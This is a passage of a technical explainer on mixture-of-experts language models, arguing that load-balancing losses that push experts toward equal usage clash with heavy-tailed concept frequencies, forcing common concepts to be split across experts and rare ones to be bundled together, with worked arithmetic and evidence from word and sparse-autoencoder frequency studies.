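# Heavy-Tailed Concept Frequencies and Uniform Expert Usage in Mixture-of-Experts Models

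## What are experts, and why are they trained to be used equally?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers rewrites in turn. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to only a few of them.

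This design is attractive because a model can grow without needing more computation per token. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. Most of the leading open language models of 2026 have this design, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). Their developers usually add a mechanism that pushes every expert towards the same load, meaning the same share of tokens. But in text, a few concepts are very common and most are rare, so the worry is that equal usage forces a model to split common concepts across experts or bundle rare ones together.

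### The layer, step by step

The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying a token's vector x by this matrix gives a raw score for each expert. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into probabilities pᵢ(x) that add up to 1. The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, runs only those, and sums their outputs with the probabilities as weights:

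y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Expertᵢ(x), over the k selected experts

Suppose there are four experts and the router gives them raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the first two experts run, and the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. (Many models rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.) The model adds this output to the vector that came in and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

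The idea of a gate that weighs local experts dates to 1991, according to Li (2026) in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, but in that early form every expert usually ran on every input, so adding experts added computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, applied top-k selection at scale, with up to 131,072 experts in one layer. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, selected only one expert per token (k = 1). Later models mostly select several small experts per token. In Li's comparison, Mixtral 8×7B selects 2 of 8, DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 and Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384. Balancing applies only to the experts that the router chooses between, not to the shared expert that some models also run on every token.

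### Collapse and idle hardware

There are two reasons for balancing, and they are easy to run together because the same mechanism usually serves both.

The first reason is that an expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. If one expert does slightly better early on, the router sends it more tokens, so it improves faster than the others and receives still more. Shazeer and colleagues observed this loop in their own models, where the router tended to send everything to the same few experts. Researchers call this outcome routing collapse, and it wastes most of the parameters that the design was supposed to add.

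Collapse made predictions worse in an experiment that Shazeer and colleagues ran on a model with 256 experts, four of them active per token. Without any balancing, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, or more than a quarter of all tokens. The effective number of experts summarizes how evenly the load is spread. It is one divided by the sum of the experts' squared shares of the total load, so it equals the full number of experts when loads are equal and 1 when a single expert takes everything. The unbalanced run had about 25 effective experts out of 256. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 in five runs with balancing losses of various strengths.

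Among those five runs, the ones that weighted both balancing losses equally used weights that ranged over a factor of a hundred, and quality hardly changed. The experiment therefore strongly supports preventing collapse, but it gives little evidence about whether exact equality is worth having, because the busiest expert took only 1.47 times the average load in the least balanced of the five, and no run had a ratio between 1.47 and 17.8.

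Collapse remains a practical problem. Hernanz reports that in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a recent model that uses two balancing mechanisms, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times its fair share after 12 trillion tokens. In a typical layer, the busiest expert stayed near 1.2 times its fair share.

Such numbers do not reliably show how common different concepts are in the text, because at least some of the imbalance in an unbalanced router has another cause. In his own small models, Hernanz traced much of an early overload to the vectors entering the first router, which all pointed partly in the same direction. Each expert's score therefore contained a component that was the same for every token, whatever the token meant, and the experts with the largest such component were chosen too often. Subtracting the average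 vector of the batch (the group of tokens processed in one training step) removed the overload and changed the loss by less than 0.003 over the first 3,000 steps.

The second reason is hardware. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and a layer finishes only when its slowest processor does. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) notes that an overloaded processor may run out of memory and that the others have to wait for it. If 4,000 tokens are split equally among four experts, each on its own processor, each expert handles 1,000. If one expert instead receives 2,500 tokens and the others 500 each, the layer takes two and a half times as long, and three processors are idle for 80% of that time.

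*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) treats the two problems separately, as routing collapse and computational imbalance. Avoiding collapse requires each expert to get enough tokens to learn from, which is a much weaker requirement than an equal number. Efficient use of hardware does require an even load, but per processor, and a processor may hold several experts whose loads average out. As Li points out, a model may do best with uneven specialisation while its hardware does best with even traffic, and a single balancing loss has to serve both goals.

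### The load-balancing loss

The standard form of that loss comes from Fedus and colleagues, who simplified an earlier pair of losses by Shazeer and colleagues into one term. For every mixture-of-experts layer, training adds to the model's ordinary prediction loss the quantity

α · E · Σ fᵢPᵢ, over all experts i

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the probability the router gives expert i, averaged over every token in the batch, including tokens sent to other experts. The factor α sets the weight of balance relative to prediction. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01.

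Suppose there are four experts, k = 1, and α is left out. If the layer is balanced, every fᵢ and every Pᵢ is 1/4, so each product is 1/16. The four products add up to 1/4, and multiplying by E = 4 gives 1. If the layer has fully collapsed, so that the first expert receives every token with probability 1, the only nonzero product is 1 × 1, and the value is 4. In an intermediate case, where the loads and probabilities are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the value is 4 × 0.52 = 2.08. Whenever the probabilities match the loads, the value is the number of experts divided by the effective number of experts. The effective number in the intermediate case is 1.92.

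The formula needs both fᵢ and Pᵢ because training adjusts parameters by following gradients, and fᵢ has no useful gradient. It is a count, so a tiny change in the router's weights either leaves it the same or makes it jump. Pᵢ changes smoothly. The gradient on each Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so training pushes the busiest expert's probability down most strongly, and because the probabilities add up to 1, those of the less busy experts rise.

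Because the loss depends on averages over a batch, a router can assign all of each token's probability to one expert and still reach the balanced value of 1, provided that the tokens suited to each expert appear in equal numbers. The value is also an unreliable measure of the load. If the router gives the first of four experts a probability of 0.28 for every token and the other three 0.24 each, the first expert receives every token, yet the value is only 1.12.

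Papers also define fᵢ differently, which matters when comparing them. When k is larger than 1, some divide by k so that the balanced value is still 1. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) counts every selection without dividing, so its balanced value is k.

### Other ways to impose the same target

A blunter method is a hard capacity limit. Fedus and colleagues set each expert's limit at the number of tokens in a batch divided by the number of experts, times a capacity factor slightly above 1. Tokens over the limit skipped the layer. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a factor of 1.25, the limit is 312. Lewis and colleagues instead treated routing as an assignment problem, giving every expert exactly the same number of tokens and choosing the matching with the highest total score. They did this only in training. In use, each token goes to its highest-scoring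 expert, because balancing a whole passage would let later tokens affect how earlier ones are routed, which a model that predicts the next token must not allow. Expert choice, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, has the same problem. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated that a nine-layer model with 16 experts and two per token could leak about 50 bits of information per token about later tokens, enough to identify the next one. Their own method adds a bias to each expert's score when the layer selects the top k experts, but not when it weighs their outputs. After each batch, the method lowers the bias of every overloaded expert and raises that of every underloaded expert by a small fixed step.

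Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the loss because its gradients compete with the gradients for predicting text. When they varied α between 0 and 0.01, low values led to collapse and high values clearly hurt the model, whereas the 2017 results had been flat. In their model with 3 billion parameters, the bias reduced the busiest expert's excess over its fair share from 52% to 4%, and perplexity fell slightly, from 7.97 to 7.92. Teng and colleagues found that the loss worked better than the bias. Their model with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 0.6625 on seven benchmarks with the loss and 0.6431 with the bias, and a smaller model showed the same order even at the step size that Wang and colleagues had recommended. It is unclear which result generalises, and developers seem to hedge. According to Hernanz, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 use the bias together with a balance loss, MiMo-V2.6 uses the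 bias, Kimi K3 computes its bias directly from the scores, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still uses a loss.

The bias removes the competing gradient, but it still changes which experts process a token. The target is the same as before: equal shares.

### Why one concept per expert would be useful

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. They want each part to be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept. A concept here is a property that a person could name and that some tokens have and others lack, such as being a French word or closing a bracket in computer code. Most single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) describe in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* as a network representing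 more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. The features then interfere with each other, but this does little harm as long as few of them are present at once.

Experts are an appealing alternative to neurons as units for interpreting a model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that a person may be able to understand a whole expert as one module, because the router sends it only a restricted set of tokens. A layer also has perhaps a few hundred experts, compared with many thousands of neurons. If each expert stood for a single concept, the routing record would show which concepts the model had used on a given token, and one could remove an ability by disabling one expert. However, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, note that standard designs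 tune experts and routing for load balance rather than for meaning. They also describe designs such as MONET and MxD, which build hundreds of thousands of very small experts in the hope of having about as many experts as there are features.

The more common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the activations (the internal vectors) of a finished model. It represents each vector as a combination of a few active units, or latents, from a large dictionary, and reconstructs the original from them. Because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to have a narrower meaning than a neuron. The reconstruction is never exact, and Herbst and colleagues stress that training an autoencoder for every layer takes a lot of compute. A version of the same question arises for latents as for experts, since a larger dictionary can replace one broad latent with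 several narrow ones, an effect known as feature splitting.

How common each concept is matters for both tools, and the usual reference point is Zipf's law. In a long text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its frequency rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Such distributions are called heavy-tailed because a few items are very common, but the many rare ones still make up a substantial part of the total. Under a uniform usage target, by contrast, each of 256 experts should receive the same share of the tokens.

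## Why can equal usage not match unequal concepts?

The conflict is arithmetic, and it is easiest to see in a simplified layer. Suppose that each token carries exactly one concept, the router sends each token to exactly one expert, and each of the E experts receives 1/E of the tokens. A concept's frequency p is the share of tokens that carry it, so in this layer the frequencies of all concepts add up to 1.

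If a concept's frequency p is above 1/E, one expert cannot take all of the concept's tokens without exceeding its share, so the concept must be split across at least Ep experts, rounded up to a whole number. If p is below 1/E, an expert that took only this concept's tokens would fall short of its share, so it has to bundle them with tokens of other concepts. A concept can have a single expert to itself only if p is exactly 1/E.

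For example, suppose four experts serve four concepts, A to D, with frequencies of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Each expert must receive 25% of the tokens, so A has enough tokens for 2.4 experts and needs three. Two of them can serve A alone. The third takes the remaining 10% of tokens from A and all 15% from C, and the fourth takes B and D. A common concept therefore usually causes bundling as well as splitting, because the tokens left over after it has filled whole experts must share an expert with another concept. With E experts, a concept of frequency p can fill at most Ep experts by itself, rounded down.

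Yang (2025), in *Latent Prototype Routing*, treats the number of experts as an estimate of how many clusters the tokens form, and observes that the clusters differ greatly in size, so using experts strictly equally reduces "semantic purity". Yang still aims for nearly equal loads, using a router designed to keep the clusters distinct. All three balanced models that Yang compared with standard ones had a slightly higher test loss, for instance 3.685 against 3.666. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open mixture-of-experts model, conjectures that forcing roughly equal use could prevent experts from specialising in particular domains. But the model did better with the balancing loss, because without it most experts in the first layer went nearly unused.

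In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router with a fixed expert for each token in the vocabulary, so a common token could not be split between experts. They assigned the most frequent tokens first, giving each token to the expert with the lowest load so far. This made the loads much more even than random assignment did, but not equal, because some tokens were more frequent than an equal share. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) describes such imbalance as to some extent inevitable when each token has one fixed expert, and explains that it worsens as the number of experts grows because each expert's equal share gets smaller. In a simulation in that paper, assigning tokens to the least-loaded expert helped with 64 experts but made no significant difference with 512. To reach equal usage, a model has to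 split these very frequent tokens across several experts.

### An example with 10,000 concepts

Suppose there are 10,000 concepts and each concept's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. How closely real concepts follow this curve is an empirical question. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 is about 9.79, so the concept at rank r appears in 1/(9.79r) of the tokens. That is 10.2% for the most common concept, 5.1% for the second, 3.4% for the third, and about 0.001% for the last.

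With 64 experts, an equal share is 1.56% of the tokens. Six concepts each exceed that share, and the most common one takes up 6.5 shares, so it needs at least seven experts. At most 14 experts can each be filled by just one of these six concepts. The other 50 experts must handle the remaining tokens from those six, plus all the tokens from the other 9,994 concepts.

The number of concepts in each expert depends on how they are arranged. One simple arrangement is to pack by rank, filling the first expert starting with the most common concept, then moving down the list and on to the next expert each time one is full. The 75 most common concepts then fill the first 32 experts, and the other 32 experts hold more than 9,900 concepts. The last expert holds about 1,400 of these.

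The obvious remedy is to add experts, but this works slowly:

| Experts | Equal share | Concepts above a share | Experts the commonest concept needs | Concepts below a share | Most experts that can hold one concept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 64 | 1.56% | 6 | 7 | 9,994 | 14 |
| 512 | 0.195% | 52 | 53 | 9,948 | 217 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,021 | 1,022 | 8,979 | 7,235 |
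| 98,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 | 10,013 | 0 | about 93,800 |

With 10,000 experts, there are as many experts as concepts, yet the most common concept needs 1,022 experts and about 90% of concepts are still too rare to fill one. For even the rarest concept to fill an expert, the model needs roughly 98,000 experts, about 10,000 of them for the most common concept. Even that many would not remove bundling entirely. The third most common concept, for instance, would fill about 3,337.5 experts, and the remaining half would have to share an expert with other concepts. Such leftovers would occupy about 4% of the experts.

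The last two columns of the table show that with 10,000 experts, up to 72% of the experts could be monosemantic, although nearly 90% of the concepts would have to share an expert. Someone who inspected experts at random could reasonably conclude that the layer was easy to interpret, even though the expert that handles a particular rare concept would usually handle other concepts too.

### Too few experts, or unequal frequencies?

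Equal usage causes only part of the result in this example. The other cause is that there are more concepts than experts, so bundling would occur under any routing, balanced or not, as long as every concept has to go to some expert. Even if all 10,000 concepts were equally frequent, each of the 64 experts would still have to hold about 156 of them.

When concept frequencies are unequal, uniform usage requires splitting the most frequent concepts across experts. Equally frequent concepts would hardly need splitting, since each would take up far less than one expert's share of usage. Unequal frequencies also make the number of concepts per expert very uneven, with some experts handling a fraction of one concept and others more than a thousand whole ones. Dropping the uniform target would remove the need to split concepts, but there would still be fewer experts than concepts.

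### Measuring splitting and bundling in bits

Entropy puts both effects on one scale. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about its value. In bits, it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that one has to ask on average to find the value out. Pick a token at random and consider its concept and its expert. There are two ways to add up the uncertainty about the pair, and they must give the same total:

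H(expert) + H(concept | expert) = H(concept) + H(expert | concept)

The term H(concept | expert) is the uncertainty about a token's concept once its expert is known. It measures bundling and is zero only if no expert mixes concepts. H(expert | concept) is the uncertainty about a token's expert once its concept is known. It measures splitting and is zero only if all tokens of each concept go to one expert.

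Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, used these two terms, each rescaled so that 1 is perfect, to grade clusterings of data such as documents. They pointed out that the two goals conflict, since one giant cluster never divides a class but mixes them all, while a separate cluster for every item does the reverse. They also criticised a common score called purity, which measures only how mixed each cluster is and tends to improve as the number of clusters grows. The same criticism applies to *routing purity*, which Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) use in *MoE Routing Testbed* to measure expert specialisation. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its main domain, averaged over experts, so a layer can score perfectly while dividing each domain among many experts.

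When loads are equal, H(expert) takes its largest possible value, log₂E, which is 6 bits for 64 experts. In the example, H(concept) is about 9.5 bits. Rearranging the identity gives

bundling = 9.5 − 6 + splitting

so at least 3.5 bits of bundling remain, and every additional bit of splitting adds a bit of bundling. Splitting cannot be zero here, because six concepts exceed a share. If each of the six fills as many whole experts as it can and puts the rest of its tokens into one more, splitting comes to about 0.47 bits, the least that equal loads allow. The true minimum for bundling is therefore about 4.0 bits, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among 16 equally likely concepts.

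The same calculation for 10,000 equally frequent concepts gives an H(concept) of 13.3 bits and at least 7.3 bits of bundling. By this measure, a heavy-tailed distribution causes less bundling than a flat one with the same number of concepts, because the measure averages over tokens and many tokens carry common concepts whose experts are pure or nearly so. Rare concepts, however, are bundled more heavily than they would be under a flat distribution. When concepts are packed by rank, the rarest share an expert with about 1,400 others, whereas a flat distribution would put 156 concepts in each expert.

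### What the balancing loss rewards

*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) notes that the usual balancing loss, leaving out its weight α, equals E divided by the effective number of experts whenever the router's average probabilities match the loads. The loss is therefore lowest at equal loads, which *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) derives in two lines. Minimising the sum of the squared loads, Σ fᵢ², when the loads must add up to 1 means setting the derivative for each expert, 2fᵢ, to the same constant, which makes all the loads equal. *LoRA-Mixer* concludes that balancing losses hinder specialisation, but the derivation does not show this. With 64 concepts of equal frequency and 64 experts, a router that gave each concept its own expert would also minimise the loss. Perfect specialisation conflicts with equal loads when the concepts have unequal frequencies.

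In the example, the conflict is severe. If each of the 10,000 concepts has its own expert, the loads equal the concept frequencies, the effective number of experts is only about 58, and the load-balancing loss is about 172, compared with a minimum of 1. At the weight of 0.01 that Fedus and colleagues chose, this loss adds about 1.7 to the training objective, whereas a balanced layer adds 0.01. For comparison, the entire test loss of Yang's models was about 3.7.

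This does not mean that less balance is always better for interpretation. The next table compares three ways to assign the 10,000 concepts to 64 experts. The first has equal loads and as little splitting as possible. The second gives each of the seven most common concepts its own expert and divides the rest equally among the other 57, without splitting any. The third gives each of the 63 most common concepts its own expert and puts the rest in the last one.

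| Arrangement | Splitting (bits) | Bundling (bits) | Busiest expert's load, in equal shares | Balancing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loads | 0.47 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven concepts with their own expert | 0 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 63 concepts with their own expert | 0 | 6.2 | 33 | 18 |

Exactly equal loads produce more splitting and more bundling than the second arrangement, although the difference in bits is modest. The third arrangement makes 63 of the 64 experts monosemantic, but it puts about 9,900 concepts and more than half of all tokens in the remaining expert. An interpretability researcher might prefer any of the three, depending on whether the aim is to keep common concepts whole, keep rare ones apart, or have as many monosemantic experts as possible.

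In an experiment by Candocia and colleagues on artificial data, penalizing uneven use moved the effective number of experts away from the number the data implied. They fitted 16 simple experts to data from six clusters, with and without a penalty that has a different formula from the loss above but the same target. Without the penalty, the effective number was 6.09 when the clusters were equally large and 3.82 when they were unequal, close to the 3.79 implied by their true sizes. A weak penalty raised these numbers to about 7.0 and 5.4 without reducing the share of runs that recovered the data's structure. Moderate to strong penalties also raised the numbers, but they cut that share from 100% with equal clusters and 85% with unequal ones to between 25% and 45%.

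Success also dropped with equal clusters, which is consistent with equal usage splitting them. With 16 experts, each of six equal clusters amounts to 2.7 experts' shares of the usage, so equal usage would split every cluster. Equal usage forces clusters to be split when there are too many experts and bundled when there are too few. However, the clusters were clearly separated and the experts were linear functions, so the drop in success may not carry over to language models.

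### Several experts per token

Most current models send each token to k of their E experts instead of one, so an expert's equal share is k/E of the tokens. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) uses this share in its formula, where each expert should receive Tk/E tokens from a batch of T. In DeepSeek-V3, where 8 of 256 experts are active for each token, an equal share is 3.1% of the tokens.

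When each token visits k of E equally used experts, and all k must belong to the token's concept, a concept can have exactly k experts to itself only if its frequency is k/E. A more frequent concept needs more than k experts, and a less frequent one has to share. In the example, with 8 of 256 experts active, three concepts exceed the 3.1% threshold. The most common one needs 27 experts, and each of its tokens visits eight of them. Splitting experts into smaller pieces and selecting proportionally more of them does not relax the condition, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of k to E. A layer that selects 8 of 256 experts has the same threshold as one that selects 1 of 32.

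Falke and colleagues built a case in which the condition holds exactly. They trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, using 32 experts and selecting four per token. Each language made up an eighth of the data, which equals 4/32, so every language could have four experts of its own at equal load. They made the languages equal in size so that balancing would not conflict with specialisation. Their results therefore show how routers behave when frequency and load do not conflict across the data as a whole.

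In a second reading of top-k routing, each of a token's k experts might handle a different concept. This reading is more natural for real text, where one token can be a French word, a verb and part of a quotation at the same time. The concept frequencies no longer add up to 1, but an expert devoted to one concept still has a load equal to that concept's frequency. The threshold is still k/E, and only the number of experts that share a concept changes. With 8 of 256 experts active, a concept present in 10.2% of tokens would need four experts under this reading, compared with 27 under the first.

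### What the argument assumes

The derivation assumes that the list of concepts is fixed, the target is hard, and a single expert is the unit of meaning.

A fixed list of concepts is needed because their frequencies depend on how finely they are divided. For example, French tokens are common, but French verbs in the past tense are rarer. Without a fixed list, if the seven experts that share the most common concept each took a recognisable part of it, one could say that the layer had found seven narrower concepts and split none. It is also unclear whether every token has a concept by which a router should sort it. Falke and colleagues tested a router that sent tokens to experts strictly by language. When it did so for all tokens, including digits, punctuation and names that occur in every language, it predicted text worse than learned routing. It did best, and beat all the learned routers,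 when the rule applied to about half of the tokens and the rest could go to any expert.

Methods differ in how strictly they enforce equal usage. The matching procedure of Lewis and colleagues produces exactly equal loads in training, so the arithmetic applies to it literally. With a balancing loss, Hou and Yurtsever point out, training settles where the gradient of the loss cancels the gradient of the prediction objective, so some imbalance remains if prediction favours uneven loads. A larger α reduces this imbalance but never removes it. A bias that accumulates past errors keeps changing until the persistent imbalance is gone.

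They tested this by continuing to train an existing model, with 64 experts and eight active per token, on code alone. With a loss weight of 0.01, the busiest expert received 5.4 times its equal share, compared with 6.8 times without balancing. Raising the weight to 0.8 reduced this to 1.6 times, but perplexity rose from 2.19 to 2.27 on code and from 7.21 to 7.77 on the kind of text used earlier. With their accumulating bias, the busiest expert received 1.9 times its equal share, and perplexity was 2.19 on code and 7.39 on the earlier kind of text. At the weakest of these settings, even a fairly common concept could have kept its own experts.

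The argument changes little if loads are only roughly equal. If each expert can receive up to 1.2 times an equal share, about the load of the busiest expert in a typical layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra, five of the six concepts in the 64-expert example still exceed the limit. A capacity limit alone is a weaker constraint because it sets only a maximum. Very common concepts must still split or lose tokens, but a rare concept can have a nearly idle expert to itself.

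A hard target must also specify the set of tokens over which loads are equal, and p is the concept's frequency within that set. If a model balances loads within a single German article, German has a frequency of 1 and must be spread over all the experts, however rare it is in the training data. Falke and colleagues found that balancing over more sequences at once allowed better combinations of even use and specialisation. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) goes furthest, requiring equal loads only on average over all the data. This removes conflicts caused by the chance mix of concepts in a batch, but a concept that is common in the data as a whole still exceeds one expert's share.

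In Hou and Yurtsever's model, the effect of balancing depended on the set of tokens. They measured the mutual information between expert and domain, H(domain) − H(domain | expert), which is how much knowing the expert reduces uncertainty about which of seven domains a token came from. After training on a mixed collection of text, it was 0.145 with their bias and 0.146 without balancing. After training on code alone, where the code domain had a frequency of 1, it was 0.074 with the bias and 0.137 without. The first comparison is encouraging for equal usage, but it is limited evidence because the largest possible value was 1.95. Even without balancing, the router separated the domains only slightly, so it had little separation to lose.

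The last assumption, that one expert is the unit of meaning, can fail if meaning lies in combinations of experts. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 256, so a rare concept could have a distinctive combination even if it had no expert of its own.

Even if all three assumptions hold, it doesn't follow that the concepts in a bundle must be unrelated, because the arithmetic restricts only their total frequency. With thousands of rare concepts to distribute, a router has a lot of freedom to put plant names in one expert and legal terms in another, as long as each group adds up to a share. But if plant names amount to 1.3 shares, some of them have to go to other experts, perhaps one for animal names or one for legal terms.

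Which of these happens depends on what helps the model predict text, and grouping similar tokens does not always help. With fixed assignments to 64 experts, Roller and colleagues found that placing similar tokens in the same expert gave a perplexity of 23.90, worse than the 23.17 they got by spreading similar tokens across all the experts. The grouped assignment had no balancing step, which may explain part of the difference, but a random assignment was not balanced either and reached 23.22.

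## How uneven are concept frequencies?

The example with 10,000 concepts assumed that a concept's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a body of text, so this can't be checked directly. Researchers have instead counted words, the latents of sparse autoencoders, and the names of things in image captions. All of these are very uneven, but frequency falls much more steeply in some than in others, and that steepness largely determines how much splitting is needed to use experts equally.

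### Words

In one collection of English text, "the" occurs almost 70,000 times and "of" just over 36,000 times, close to the two-to-one ratio that Zipf's law predicts. In the law's general form, frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, where the exponent α measures how steeply frequency falls with rank. The word at rank 1,000 is a tenth as common as the word at rank 100 if α is 1, and about a third as common if α is 0.5.

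*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) uses a version of Zipf's law with an offset β, in which frequency is proportional to 1/(rank + β)^α. For words, α is about 1 and β about 2.7. The offset flattens the top of the curve and hardly changes the rest. With these values, the most common word is only 1.27 times as common as the second, which is far off for "the" and "of". A curve can therefore fit a whole vocabulary well and still be wrong about the first few words.

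Plots of frequency against rank also look more regular than the data behind them. Piantadosi points out that even if all words were equally likely, some would appear more often than others in a sample, and sorting them by count would produce a falling curve. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) avoided ranks and tested the distribution of the frequencies themselves in 31,075 texts. The best of three simple versions of Zipf's law was compatible with about 40% of the texts. Word frequencies in the other texts may be just as uneven, but they do not follow the formula closely enough to pass the test.

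Word frequencies are only a proxy for concept frequencies. One word can have several meanings, and people read some phrases as a single unit. *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words* (Williams, Lessard and colleagues, 2014) gives "New York City" as an example. The most frequent words are also mostly grammatical words. In a computer simulation in *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017), a Zipf curve appeared only when both word classes differed in size and meanings differed in how specific they were, so the curve for words partly reflects grammar.

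Similar caution applies to tokens, the units that a router sorts. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) starts from Zipf's law for words and phrases and treats each token as a single feature, although a token's meaning usually depends on its context. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that measured token frequencies have an exponent near 1.

### Latents

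Latents are more relevant to the argument, because they describe a model's internal vectors. Ayonrinde (2024) examined how often each latent fired in open autoencoders from OpenAI, in order to set unequal usage quotas for latents in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. A Zipf curve fitted the firing rates with an R² of 0.982 (1 is a perfect fit), and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired less often than the curve predicted. For activations with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, the curve's exponent was about 1.0 and its offset about 6.8.

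Later measurements also show very uneven firing rates, but the exponents vary. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, with a looser fit (R² of 0.868 to 0.887) and again a sharp drop among the rarest latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found much flatter curves in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the exponent was 0.74 with 16,000 latents and 0.57 with 32,000. The latent at rank 10,000 fires about 1/14 as often as the one at rank 100 if the exponent is 0.57, and about 1/250 as often if it is 1.20.

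The studies used different kinds of autoencoder and fitted different ranges of ranks, so it is hard to say which exponent is more typical. Peter and Søgaard counted firings on only 100,000 tokens, which leaves the rates of rare latents uncertain. The sharp drop at the end would also have steepened the line if their fitted range included it. In both studies larger dictionaries had flatter curves, whereas Ayonrinde found that similar settings worked across sizes.

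At least two things could explain why the rarest latents fire less often than expected. Ayonrinde suggests that a latent that seldom fires gets few training updates, becomes less useful, and so fires even less. But according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the frequencies of very rare words also fall faster than the main curve predicts, with an exponent above 2, so part of the shortfall could come from the text itself.

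### Why latents are not concepts

Using latents as evidence about concepts is partly circular, because an autoencoder's builders choose how many latents it has and, directly or indirectly, how many fire per token. In each of Peter and Søgaard's autoencoders, 1 in every 256 latents was active on any token, so the average firing rate was 0.39% regardless of the text. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods for writing text that activates chosen latents, scales its frequency cut-offs to the size of the dictionary. A Gemma Scope latent counts as frequent if it fires on more than 0.5% of tokens, but the threshold is 0.061% for a set with 131,000 latents per dictionary.

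Training may also shape the curve. Ayonrinde speculates that latents which happen to be most active early on receive the most updates, improve, and then become useful on more tokens, much like the loop that causes routing collapse. The firing rates followed a Zipf curve up to about rank 3,000 before training and up to about rank 24,000 after it. An untrained latent has not learned any concept, so a Zipf-like curve among the most active latents is weak evidence about concepts. The longer curve after training fits the speculation, but it would also appear if the latents had learned concepts that differ in frequency.

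Michaud and colleagues warn that latents may not match concepts one to one. A narrow latent can take over some of a broader one's tokens (absorption), a latent can stand for a combination of concepts, and many latents can each cover a small part of one continuous feature. If ten latents split a frequent concept, each fires less often than the concept occurs, while a latent that covers several rare concepts fires more often than any one of them occurs. Both errors make concept frequencies look more even than they are, so the true curve could be steeper than the flattest measurements suggest.

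The most active latents are especially hard to interpret. Some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers had suspected these were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the directions of these latents from a model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no very active latents. It learned many more when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less active latents. The very active latents therefore reflect something in the model. Some track concepts that a person could name, such as a word's part of speech or its position in a sentence.

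Others fit the definition of a concept less well. In one late layer, about 40% of the very active latents lined up with directions that have little direct effect on the model's next-word prediction, and their activations were hard to explain. Some latents in middle layers seemed to stand for different topics in different texts. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens came in opposite pairs, with two latents representing one direction. So the highest frequencies on a latent curve can't be taken directly as the frequencies of the most common concepts.

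### Counting named concepts

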